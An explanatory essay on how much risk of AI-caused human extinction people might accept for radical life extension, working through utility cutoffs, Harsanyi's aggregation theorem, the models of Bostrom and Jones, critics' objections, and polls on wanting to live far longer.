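# Radical Life Extension, Utility Monsters and Society's Tolerance of AI Risk

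## The choice about AI's pace and how individual preferences are added

Radical life extension means using medicine to let people live for centuries. Some writers on artificial intelligence think a sufficiently advanced AI could make this possible for people alive today by speeding up medical research until ageing becomes treatable. Many of them also think such an AI might kill everyone. Anyone who believes both has to decide how much risk of human extinction to accept for the chance of a much longer life, and people answer very differently. Someone who sees no upper limit on the value of a longer life may accept nearly any risk, while someone content with an ordinary lifespan may accept hardly any.

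The disagreement matters for policy because AI of this kind would arrive for everybody at once, so nobody can take the gamble privately. The standard way for economists and philosophers to turn conflicting preferences into a single decision is to represent each person's preferences by numbers, called utilities, and add them up. Unless the numbers are limited, a few people with enormous utilities can determine the decision for everyone else. The dispute is over whether a limit fixes the method or just discounts what some people sincerely want.

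### Three outcomes and two options

In simplified form, society can go ahead with the AI transition or decline it. Going ahead leads to either success, in which the transition goes well and brings radical life extension, or catastrophe, in which it kills everyone alive. Declining keeps the status quo, in which the average person has about 40 more years to live. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets that figure by subtracting a median age of a little over 30 from a global life expectancy at birth of roughly 73, and rounding.

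Declining to take the risk is not safe either, at least for the individual. For this reason, Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers to compare the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation but would still die without it, only later.

Real decisions are less stark than this. A government or a company can slow down, wait for safety research and go ahead afterwards, and most of Bostrom's paper concerns how long a wait is worth. But the two-option version already has a bearing on pace. Suppose the chance of catastrophe stands at 30% today and falls as safety work advances. Somebody willing to run a 60% risk already prefers launching now to never launching. Somebody willing to run 10% would rather do without AI altogether until the risk has dropped by two thirds. (Even the bolder of the two might gain from a short wait,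 since launching now can be better than never launching and still worse than launching next year.)

This set-up considers only people now alive and what happens in their own lives. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective and contrasts it with an impersonal one, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist. Counting future generations would change the stakes, because a catastrophe would also prevent all later lives, while a delay would only postpone success that descendants could still enjoy. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, on the impersonal view, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction.

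### One person's gamble

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, measures how much a person values an outcome by comparing it with gambles. Suppose a woman in her forties can either keep the status quo, with about 40 years left to live, or take a gamble between success and catastrophe. She takes the gamble if the chance of catastrophe is 1% and refuses it if the chance is 99%. At some chance in between, say 60%, she is indifferent. If catastrophe has utility 0 and success has utility 1, the status quo has utility 0.4, because the gamble she finds equally good has a 40% chance of success. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) builds a whole utility scale this way, using bananas and coconuts instead of lifespans.

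The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, going ahead has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 for her. This is higher than the 0.4 she gets from declining, so she goes ahead. At a 70% risk, the expected utility is 0.3, so she declines.

All this assumes that her preferences satisfy the theory's four axioms. She can compare any two prospects (completeness), and if she ranks one above a second and the second above a third, she ranks the first above the third (transitivity). Mixing the same extra possibility into two prospects doesn't change which she prefers (independence). The fourth axiom, continuity, matters most here. It excludes anyone who would refuse even the smallest chance of catastrophe whatever the prize, and anyone who would give up 40 certain years for any chance of success, however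 slim. Someone who craves a longer life may accept a 99.9% risk and still satisfy continuity, as long as she would refuse some higher risk short of certainty.

The woman's 60% is her cutoff: the highest probability of catastrophe at which she still prefers to go ahead. The general rule follows from a line of algebra. Going ahead at risk p is worth (1 − p) × success + p × catastrophe, and she wants that to exceed the status quo. Solving for p gives:

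cutoff = (success − status quo) ÷ (success − catastrophe)

where each word stands for her utility from that outcome. It may help to picture a line with catastrophe at the bottom and success at the top. The status quo sits somewhere along it, and the cutoff is the share of the line that lies above the status quo. Hers sits at 0.4, which leaves 0.6 above. Take a man who feels that an ordinary lifespan already holds most of what he wants from life. His status quo might sit at 0.9, and his cutoff is then 10%. For somebody whose utility simply equals years lived, and who expects 1,400 of them from success, the cutoff is about 97%, the figure in Bostrom's simplest model.

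The computer scientist Scott Aaronson named this kind of cutoff in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept in exchange for a prize, and said his own might be as high as 0.02. His prize was the answers to humanity's greatest questions, so his number doesn't directly show what he would risk for a longer life. Some readers took the number as his forecast that AI would cause a catastrophe, and in a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he pointed out that he had never said so. In that post he also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at about 2%. Although the two numbers are similar, a cutoff is different from an estimate of risk, and two people with the same cutoff can disagree about going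 ahead because one of them thinks AI is more dangerous.

### What a person's choices leave open

Cutoffs differ for reasons other than temperament. Bostrom expects people who are old, sick or poor to favour an earlier launch because they have less to lose than people who are secure and comfortable. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses a model that weighs economic growth against extinction, and similarly concludes that people with different incomes or different aversion to risk will feel very differently about using AI. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he asks whose tolerance will prevail. He says that if the entrepreneurs who design AI are unusually tolerant of risk, they may take gambles that the average person would refuse. Adding up everyone's utilities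 is one way to keep a single group from deciding by default.

The first problem with adding utilities is that their scale is arbitrary. The woman's scale puts catastrophe at 0 and success at 1, but both numbers were free choices. If they were −50 and 150 instead, the status quo would move to 30 and her cutoff would be (150 − 30) ÷ (150 + 50), which is still 60%. Such scales are named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who set out the theory in 1944. As with temperature scales, the zero and the size of a unit are conventions. Jones sets the utility of being dead to zero in his model and calls this "a free normalization".

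With three outcomes and two free decisions, her behaviour determines only one number, the cutoff. An observer who watched her choose among every possible gamble over these outcomes would learn only that cutoff.

For one person this hardly matters, but it does when her preferences are added to those of the man with the 10% cutoff. Her willingness to run a larger risk shows where the status quo falls between catastrophe and success on her own scale. It doesn't show how her utility range, the distance from catastrophe to success on whatever scale goes into the sum, compares with his. She may accept more risk just because she thinks less of the life she has, without caring more about a long one. Doubling all her utilities would change none of her choices but would double her effect on the total. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare adding different people's goods directly, with no common measure,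 to adding lengths and masses.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The best-known argument for adding utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He began with modest-looking conditions. Each person's preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and so do society's. The last condition, which philosophers now call ex ante Pareto, is that if everyone prefers one gamble to another, society should too. "Ex ante" means before anyone knows how the gamble turns out. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a fuller version, in which a prospect that is at least as good for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. Harsanyi proved that a society meeting these conditions must rank its options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. It multiplies each person's utility by a fixed number, adds the results and picks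 the option with the highest expected total.

A coin toss illustrates the core of the argument for adding up individual preferences. Suppose a woman and a man each need a treatment. Under one arrangement, the coin decides whether both get it or neither does. Under another, it decides which one of them gets it. Each person has an even chance either way, so neither has a reason to prefer one arrangement, and by ex ante Pareto the two are equally good for society. If treating neither has a value of zero, half the social value of treating both must equal half the value of treating only her plus half the value of treating only him. The value of treating both is therefore the sum of the two separate values. When a choice affects only her, society has to follow her preferences, so the value of treating her is her own utility times a constant, which is her weight.

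Applied to AI, the coin toss example implies that if people care only about their own survival, a 10% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of a tenth of the population chosen by lot, with no extra penalty for extinction. Readers who find this wrong are probably thinking of future generations or of people's wish that the world should go on, both of which the set-up leaves out.

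*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post, applies the theorem to an AI that would act on everyone's preferences. (CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more.) It argues that any rule other than a weighted sum can lead to a choice that everyone opposes. For example, if the risk is 5%, a regulator with a flat 1% limit would stop the woman and the man above from going ahead, even though both want to.

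This argument assumes that everyone agrees on the risk. People plainly disagree about the risk from AI, and they can all favour the same gamble for incompatible reasons. A commenter under the post brought up research on this difficulty, and someone suggested in reply that the principle should cover what people would want if they knew the true probabilities. That saves the principle, but nobody knows those probabilities for AI.

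Harsanyi's conditions do not determine the weights. In the two-person example, with both scales running from 0 to 1, equal weights give the status quo a total of 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 and going ahead a total of 2 × (1 − p), so society's cutoff is a 35% risk. The cutoff rises to 55% if the woman has nine times the man's weight and falls to 15% if he has nine times hers. Harsanyi's conditions hold in all three cases. Below a 10% risk both people want to go ahead and above 60% neither does, so ex ante Pareto decides those cases. Between 10% and 60%, the decision depends on the weights.

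Gustafsson and Kowalczyk discuss a further premise that might supply comparisons of utility between people. Under this premise, the Principle of Impartiality, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Adding it puts everyone's utilities on the same scale. But applying it requires a prior way to tell whether one person is as well off as another, and choices among gambles don't provide one. The principle also implies that people facing the same levels of well-being must share the same attitude to risk, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call incredible. Harsanyi instead held that a rational, impartial person must act as if comparisons between people were possible, even without enough facts to base them on.

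The economist Amartya Sen doubted that Harsanyi's theorem supports utilitarianism, because numbers drawn from people's attitudes to risk need not measure how well their lives go. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer him with a formal argument. They start from a utilitarian ranking of riskless options, by the sum of individual utilities. They then show that an observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of that sum, so even this defence of Harsanyi requires someone to choose the weights.

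One participant in the discussion under the forum post finds this freedom convenient. Faced with a utility monster, someone who gets far more utility from resources than anybody else, the participant would multiply that person's utilities by a small coefficient. Harsanyi's conditions allow this, but they would equally allow a society to count the monster's utilities in full.

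## How much catastrophe risk a much longer life would justify

The choice of weights doesn't matter if everybody has the same preferences, because any positive weights lead to the same decision. Jones and Bostrom both make this simplifying assumption when they calculate how much catastrophe risk would be worth running, so each result is one representative person's cutoff. Jones focuses mainly on wealth and adds longer life as an extra, while Bostrom starts from longer life.

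### Wealth runs into a ceiling

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of human extinction for each year it runs, a risk figure he says he made up. Society should stop running AI once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. For the United States today he puts the value of a year of life at about 6 years of consumption, because typical American estimates value the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left at around $10 million, or $250,000 a year, and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the same $10 million to calculate that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

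A year of life becomes more valuable as people get richer. How quickly depends on their risk aversion, which measures how fast extra consumption loses its appeal. If risk aversion equals 1, the value of a year of life rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much as now, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it equals 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. In either case, an AI twice as dangerous would not be worth running, because 10% growth divided by a 2% risk is 5, less than the 6 years of consumption that a year of life is already worth.

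The results change so sharply because utility has a ceiling whenever risk aversion exceeds 1. With risk aversion of 2, the utility of a year of life in Jones's model is 7 − 1 ÷ consumption, where consumption is measured as a multiple of today's average. Utility is 6 today, 6.5 for someone twice as rich and 6.9 for someone ten times as rich, and it never reaches 7. Even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, which is a small gain to weigh against losing all one's remaining years.

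### Longer life does not

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch and lets AI lower mortality as well. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people face a 1% yearly chance of dying, which gives them a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, a case he calls a singularity. Mortality either stays the same or halves, and halving it doubles life expectancy to 200 years. These are the cutoffs he finds:

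| Risk aversion | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, half the mortality | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

For someone with a risk aversion of 2 or 3, doubling life expectancy justifies a much larger risk of catastrophe than unlimited wealth does. Jones explains that extinction risk and lower mortality are "in the same units". Catastrophe takes away years of life and medicine adds them, so the limit on how much money can improve a single year hardly matters.

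Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year and assumes people die at 1% a year, so the value of future years falls by 2% a year and totals 1 ÷ 0.02 = 50 discounted years. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5% and raises the total to about 67. If every year is equally good, the highest justifiable risk is 1 − 50 ÷ 67, or 25%, however much a year is worth. In Jones's full formula, with risk aversion of 2 and no extra growth, the longer life alone justifies a risk of about 26%, and 10% growth raises that only to 29%.

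Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI brings only wealth, but raises it if AI also extends life. Jones's discount rate is impatience minus the birth rate, because each year's newcomers add to total welfare, and he lowers it from 1% to −0.45%. If a singularity brings only wealth, the highest acceptable risk falls to 3.1% for risk aversion of 2 and 0.9% for risk aversion of 3, since extinction now destroys a more valuable future. If it also halves mortality, both cutoffs rise to about 91%. Adding mortality to the discount rate gives 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it, equivalent to about 182 and 2,000 discounted years, respectively.

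Much of the 2,000 behind those 91% cutoffs consists of the lives of people not yet born, so the cutoffs aren't the risk anyone alive today would accept for their own sake. Jones notes that with a fixed birth rate, lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, so he adds an example in which the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. If AI doubles everyone's lifespan in that example, the cutoff is 50%, the same risk that a single person indifferent to timing would accept for twice as many years.

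All these figures come from the November 2023 working paper of *The AI Dilemma*, which *American Economic Review: Insights* published the following year (Jones, 2024). In an online discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth*, one reader matched Jones's cutoff with Aaronson's Faust parameter. Another complained that Jones leaves out the immense future that extinction would forfeit and so overvalues the risky option. That complaint fits the wealth-only cases poorly, because greater concern for the future leads to more caution in them, but it is stronger against the cases with longer life.

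### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan. In rich countries, healthy people in their early twenties have a 0.05–0.08% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If medicine could permanently keep everyone's annual risk at roughly 0.07%, a person could expect to live about 1,400 more years (1 ÷ 0.0007). He considers this estimate conservative, since a very capable AI might also prevent accidents.

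For someone who cares only about the expected number of years, the cutoff is therefore 1 − 40 ÷ 1,400, or about 97%.

The cutoff is much lower if AI turns out to be only moderately good at medicine. Bostrom also considers a gain of just 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, and the same formula gives a cutoff of 33%. If life after the transition were also twice as good as life now, the cutoff would rise to about 67% for the 20-year gain and 99% for the larger one.

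In the simplest version of Bostrom's analysis, life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%. He does not claim that society should accept a risk that high, and he then adds several factors that this version leaves out.

### Discounting limits even an endless life

The first is pure time preference, which means caring less about something just because it happens later. Bostrom keeps this separate from the chance of dying before it happens, which the model already includes. At a 3% discount rate, a year of life a century from now counts about a twentieth as much as a year lived now.

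With a constant yearly chance of death m, life expectancy is 1 ÷ m. Discounting at rate d reduces this to 1 ÷ (m + d), since every future year loses value both because the person may not reach it and because it is far off. Bostrom's status quo has m at 2.5%. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 years shrink to about 33. Even somebody who could never die would have only 1 ÷ 0.03, or 33.3, discounted years to look forward to. The cutoff for an endless life, if each year is as good as one now, is therefore

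1 − d ÷ (m + d) = m ÷ (m + d)

which is 2.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 45%. Here are the results for Bostrom's three discount rates and for no discounting:

| Discount rate | Discounted years in the status quo | Discounted years in an endless life | Cutoff for 1,400 years | Cutoff for an endless life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | No limit | 97% | 100% |
| 1.5% | 25 | 67 | 61% | 62.5% |
| 3% | 18 | 33 | 44% | 45% |
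| 5% | 13 | 20 | 32% | 33% |

The last two columns are nearly the same in every row with discounting, so at ordinary discount rates it hardly matters whether AI offers people 1,400 years or eternity. A person can want to live forever without being willing to risk almost everything for it. The top row is different because it has a cutoff of 100%, which breaks the continuity axiom.

This limit is less reassuring if people who want very long lives do not discount the future. A longevist, whose utility keeps rising with lifespan without slowing, does not discount at all. Very mild discounting makes little difference, since at 0.1% a year the cutoff for an endless life is still 96%. People who discount more heavily might also accept a higher risk if life got better, because discounting limits how much a longer life is worth, not how good each year can be. If life after the transition were ten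 times as good as life now, the cutoff would rise from 45% to 95%. Jones's ceiling on the utility of a single year would prevent this, but it concerns consumption, and someone might expect AI to improve life in other ways.

### Each extra year counts for less

Next, Bostrom drops the assumption that 1,400 years are worth exactly 35 times as much as 40. He observes that few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining life on heads and killed them at once on tails, even if heads also brought $10,000 or an extra year. Someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent to the toss without a bonus and would accept it with either one.

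He represents this with a curvature of 0.26, so utility rises with discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power of 0.74. Twice as much life is then worth about 1.67 times as much, which lowers the cutoff for doubling one's life from 50% to 40%. The number comes from health economists, who have usually found exponents between 0.65 and 0.85 when estimating how people value length of life. They presumably had ordinary lifespans in mind, and applying the result to 1,400 years is a considerable extrapolation.

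On its own, this curvature has little effect on the decision whether to go ahead. Without discounting, it lowers the cutoff for 1,400 years from 97% to 93%. With a 3% discount rate, it lowers the cutoff from 44% to 35%. It also doesn't limit the value of a longer life, because a quantity raised to the power of 0.74 grows without end. A million-year life would raise the undiscounted cutoff above 99.9%.

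Bostrom's curvature isn't comparable with Jones's risk aversion of 2 or 3. Both use the same kind of function, but Jones applies it to a person's yearly consumption and Bostrom to a person's total amount of life. Bostrom also tries an exponential function, which levels off, unlike his power function. It can justify considerably more caution when the discount rate is low and life after the transition is much better. He uses it only as a check because power functions usually fit the data better. He rejects the more drastic "full cup" view, on which life beyond about seventy adds little.

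### Whether to launch now or wait

A cutoff only compares launching now with never launching, so Bostrom also calculates how long it is worth waiting, assuming that safety research reduces the risk by the same percentage each year.

The answer for somebody who wants success above everything else is fairly simple. Call the yearly chance of dying while waiting m, the discount rate d and the rate at which the risk falls r. If the prize is so large that life before it barely counts, a year's wait costs this person a fraction m + d of its value, partly because they might die first and partly because later is worth less. Waiting also raises the chance of success. The risk p falls at a rate of r × p a year, and as a share of the present chance of success that is a gain of r × p ÷ (1 − p). Immediate launch is best when the cost is at least as large as the gain:

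m + d ≥ r × p ÷ (1 − p)

Solving for p gives Bostrom's result:

p ≤ (m + d) ÷ (m + d + r)

The formula no longer includes the size of the prize. Even an infinite prize justifies launching immediately only if the risk is below this limit, because a larger prize also gives people more reason to improve their odds of getting it. With average mortality of 2.5%, no discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year (r is then about 0.105, since the formula uses a continuous rate), the limit is about 19%. If people would live for Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of forever, it is 18.6%.

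One reader complained that the assumed lifespan could just as easily have been a million years as 1,400, and that immediate launch would then be best in all but extreme cases. Without discounting, that is wrong, because no lifespan could raise the risk limit for immediate launch above 19%. The choice of 1,400 years affects the best launch time much less than it affects the go/no-go cutoff.

Mortality makes much more difference. Consider three longevists who all want to live for ever, don't discount and would each run almost any risk if the alternative were no AI. The risk is 20% now and falls by 10% a year:

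| Chance of dying this year | Highest risk at which immediate launch is best | Risk after two years that makes a two-year delay pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | 0.7% | 19.9% |
| 2.5% (Bostrom's average person) | 19% | 16% |
| 10% (someone very old or ill) | 49% | 2.3% |

The 20-year-old should want a long delay. She would wait about 32 years if her mortality stayed that low, and somewhat less because it rises with age. The person with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch today. So an unlimited desire for life doesn't by itself make someone an accelerationist. This difference between young and old worries Bostrom, because if the people who control deployment are never very old or very sick, each new group may find its own reasons to delay the launch.

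The last column of the table comes from comparing a launch today with a launch in two years. Launching today gives the average longevist an 80% chance of success. She has about a 95% chance of surviving a two-year wait, so the delay is worthwhile only if 0.95 × (1 − new risk) is greater than 0.8, which requires the new risk to be below about 16%. A steady 10% reduction each year would bring it to 16.2%, which is slightly too high. At that rate she would gain from waiting about five months, but waiting two years would leave her slightly worse off than launching immediately. At 11% a year, the two-year delay would be worthwhile.

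The benefit of waiting does not rise steadily with the speed of safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50%, with the average mortality, 1,400 years of life and no discounting. Bostrom's formula then gives these waiting times:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best waiting time |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 5% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years |

The longest waits come at intermediate research speeds. If research is very slow, people die while little improves, and if it is very fast, a short wait is enough.

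Discounting can make the best launch date earlier or later. When a year after the transition is no better than a year now, discounting makes the distant centuries worth less, which favors waiting. A 3% rate lowers the limit on the catastrophe risk that would justify immediate launch from 18.6% to about 15%. When life after the transition would be enormously better, impatient people want it to begin soon, and in the extreme case the same 3% rate raises the limit from 19% to 34%. For anyone who discounts, length of life alone can't produce the infinite prize in the formula.

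A steady rate of safety progress is a simplification. Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have built a system with the dangerous capabilities and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. Most of these gains would come within weeks or months. In this version of the model, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years at that point, and sometimes to reach it faster. Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A two-year delay at that stage might easily bring a 20% risk below 16%, while the same delay earlier might not.

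Jones's model does not include a pause, but Houlden (2024) added one in *'The AI Dilemma'*, which also summarises Jones's work for non-economists. In August 2025 he reported that a coding error had made his program return local optima, and that after correcting it he found pauses worthwhile in some cases where he previously had not. Such results are sensitive to this kind of error because the expected value often changes little over a long range of dates.

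### Objections to counting life-years

The sharpest published criticism of Bostrom's paper comes from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects first to the restriction to people alive today. Bostrom's earlier work stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and Häggström thinks Bostrom can't escape responsibility for the new conclusions by saying that he is only exploring one perspective. He has chosen to publish this analysis first and to leave the other for a future that may not arrive. (Bostrom does state in the paper that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.)

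Häggström's other two objections concern the living. He says most people's preferences are nothing like a wish to maximise their own healthy years. If asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they would probably find the question absurd. He considers it paternalistic to reply that they are confused about their own interests, and he can't accept such paternalism when it exposes everyone to a large risk of death. He also points out that Bostrom never mentions consent. Requiring unanimous consent would amount to a ban, so Häggström asks for the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

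Readers made similar points when Bostrom posted the paper online, and he answered some of them. He agreed that people care about more than their own years, and said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible mixture of views, and that it's useful to see what each part implies before combining them. He added that governments in practice do far more for their present citizens than for future generations. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether they exist. The critic seems to be right, and a small amount of concern about whether future people exist changes the results considerably.

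In the case above, the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best launch date for people now alive is 8.8 years away, when the risk will be 32% and they can expect to live about 774 years on average. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait almost 22 years and launch at a risk of about 16%. This test, which one commenter suggested, works because moving the launch by a few years barely changes their life expectancy. A modest concern for future generations therefore halves the risk, while a much larger change in how long people would live after a successful launch would hardly affect it.

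Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If so, the simplest model would also justify killing 97% of people to let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and doesn't account for how lives are distributed. He added that deliberately killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead, even if the expected deaths are the same, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These are reasons to reject the lottery, but they don't explain why gambling with everyone's survival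 is acceptable. Jones accepts that his model treats the lottery and the gamble alike, and says that people who see a difference might want lower cutoffs for acceptable risk.

Some readers thought the list of outcomes was too short. An AI transition could leave people alive in conditions worse than death, for example in permanent servitude to whoever controlled the AI. If the bad outcome were as far below death as 1,400 years of life are above it, the cutoff would be (1,400 − 40) ÷ 2,800, or 49%, instead of 97%. Others asked why the choice had to be between AI and an ordinary death when longevity research or preserving people's brains might also save them. Bostrom welcomed progress in both as a way to make longer delays worthwhile. He doubted that many people would choose preservation, since few do now, and expected medical progress to remain slow without advanced AI. In one example in his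 paper, people expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch would then lead to no more deaths among existing people than waiting less than ten years does now.

AI might also not extend everybody's life. Suppose it gave 1,400 years to a tenth of the population and left the rest with 40. The average would be 176 years. Judged by that average, a catastrophe risk of up to 77% would be justified, but nine people in ten would be accepting the risk without gaining any years.

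The models leave out differences of this kind because they use one utility function for everyone. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, but in the calculations each person gets the same utility from the same amount of life. Jones multiplies one person's utility by the size of the population, and population size then cancels out of the decision. The cutoff is therefore the same for eight billion people as for one, and nobody's desire for a longer life can outweigh anyone else's.

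## Who values an indefinite lifespan, and how strongly

Some people would like to live for centuries and others would be content to reach 85, but Jones's and Bostrom's models each use a single representative person. Discussions of AI often fail to distinguish between wanting a very long life, placing no upper limit on its value, and wanting faster AI development. A person can hold the first attitude without the second, or the second without the third.

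### Wanting more years and gambling for them

Imagine two people who would always take a longer life over a shorter one, and who both expect 40 more years without AI. One is a longevist who values every year equally. For the other, n more years have a utility of n ÷ (n + 40), which always rises with n but never reaches 1. These are the highest risks of immediate death that each would accept for a longer life:

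| Years on offer | Longevist's cutoff | Other person's cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 99.6% | 49.8% |
| Endless | 100% | 50% |

If a pollster asked them whether they wanted to live forever, both would say yes. Only questions about risk would tell them apart.

Someone can place no limit on the value of life and still not want AI sooner, like the healthy 20-year-old longevist who would wait for decades. Another longevist might think that advanced AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone, and that ordinary medicine has a 5% chance of giving her a 1,400-year life. If she would otherwise live 40 more years, she can expect 14 years with AI (1% of 1,400) and 108 without it (5% of 1,400 plus 95% of 40), so she would ban it. Many people also want AI quickly for reasons unrelated to lifespan. Aaronson wanted knowledge, and Jones's first model is about money.

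### What longevity advocates ask for

Advocates of life extension talk a great deal about health. *Asking the Right Question* (2017), a post on Fight Aging!, a website that promotes rejuvenation research, describes the goal as "younger for longer" and complains that this message never sticks, however often advocates repeat it. *If Death Were Optional, Would You Still Choose It?*, an article from the longevity organisation Lifespan.io, welcomes a YouGov poll question for including the words "healthy and young". Earlier polls often left them out, which changed the answers.

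The more recent online post *my hobby running deranged surveys* describes how its author began paying a polling service in early 2025 to ask Americans odd questions. The author is "personally a big fan of not dying" and expected most Americans to disagree.

Agreeing with any of these statements does not imply a willingness to take a particular risk. A person can want to stay young for longer and still refuse a 5% chance of dying tomorrow to achieve it.

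### The answer depends on the offer

In March and April 2013, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* survey asked 2,012 American adults by telephone whether they would want treatments that slow ageing and let them live to at least 120. Of these, 56% said no, although 68% thought most other people would say yes. About half thought such treatments would be bad for society. More than half had heard nothing about the idea before the call, so many of the answers were first reactions.

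Bostrom expects old people to favour an earlier AI launch, but Pew Research Center found that 34% of people aged 50 and over wanted life-extending treatments, compared with 42% of younger adults. People with few years left to lose may also have little interest in living much longer.

Pew Research Center's *On average, Americans want to live until they're 91* (2025) reports on a September 2025 survey that asked 8,750 adults, "If you had a choice, until what age would you want to live?" The median answer was 90, the same as in 2013. Men gave an average of 93 and women 88. In 2025, 29% wanted to reach 100, while in 2013, 9% wanted to live past 100. This is weak evidence of a change, because the 2013 figure leaves out everyone who said exactly 100.

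Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 178* (2025) did not accept answers above 200, so anyone who wanted to live longer had to enter 200. Only 7% gave an age of 120 or more, but the limit could still have a large effect on the average. Suppose 1% of respondents entered 200 but wanted to live to 10,000. Counting their true wishes would raise the mean from 91 to about 189 and leave the median at 90.

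Neither of Pew's questions mentioned good health. A survey described in Fight Aging!'s *There is Widespread Desire for Extended Longevity* (2016) asked 1,000 people whether they wanted to live to 85, to 120, to 150 or indefinitely, and varied the health it offered. When offered only a youthful mind or only a youthful body, 65% chose to live to 85, compared with 20% when offered both.

Barnett and Helphrey (2021), in *Who wants to live forever?*, asked 593 young adults and 318 older ones about a hypothetical life-extension treatment. According to Futurism, the treatment was a pill that would let people live forever at their current age, which is a much better offer at 20 than at 85. The "deranged surveys" question offered perfect health and youth, and respondents could change their minds later if they got bored. The polling company objected to stating explicitly that they could die at any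 time. In August 2026, McKeever, in *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*, reported on a poll of 1,000 American adults for National Geographic, in which people were asked whether they would pause their biological age at a particular year.

| Survey | Offer | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2013 | Treatments to slow ageing and live to at least 120 | 38% |
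| Barnett and Helphrey | A pill to live forever at one's current age | 33% |
| Survey described by Fight Aging! | An unlimited lifespan with a youthful body and mind (other choices: 85, 120, 150) | 42% |
| *my hobby running deranged surveys* | Living forever in perfect health and youth | 66% |
| McKeever | Pausing one's biological age | 61% |

Between a third and two thirds of Americans want a radically longer life, depending on the question. Frailty seems to put many people off. In the National Geographic poll, 64% would accept a shorter life if it guaranteed that they would never decline. Worries about overpopulation and inequality may matter less than people claim. When the "deranged surveys" post repeated the question and stipulated that both problems had been solved, the results hardly changed.

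The 66% comes with caveats. The post doesn't name the polling company, whose terms forbid it, and a comment puts the samples at 200 to 500 people, which implies a margin of error of roughly four to seven points. But the same author asked other questions that help separate wanting a long life from wanting AI. Only 35% thought that extending healthy life should be a top priority for humanity. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. If these samples represent the same public, at least 41% of Americans would like to live forever and also think building superintelligence is a bad idea, because 66% and 75% add up to 141%. (The superintelligence question may not have made people think of longer lives. Some might answer differently if it did.)

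### Few surveys ask about risk

To find people's cutoffs, a survey would have to ask what risk of extinction they would accept for the benefits of AI. *quick polls on agi doom*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked at what probability of doom developing artificial general intelligence becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people responded, all of them visitors who chose to take part.

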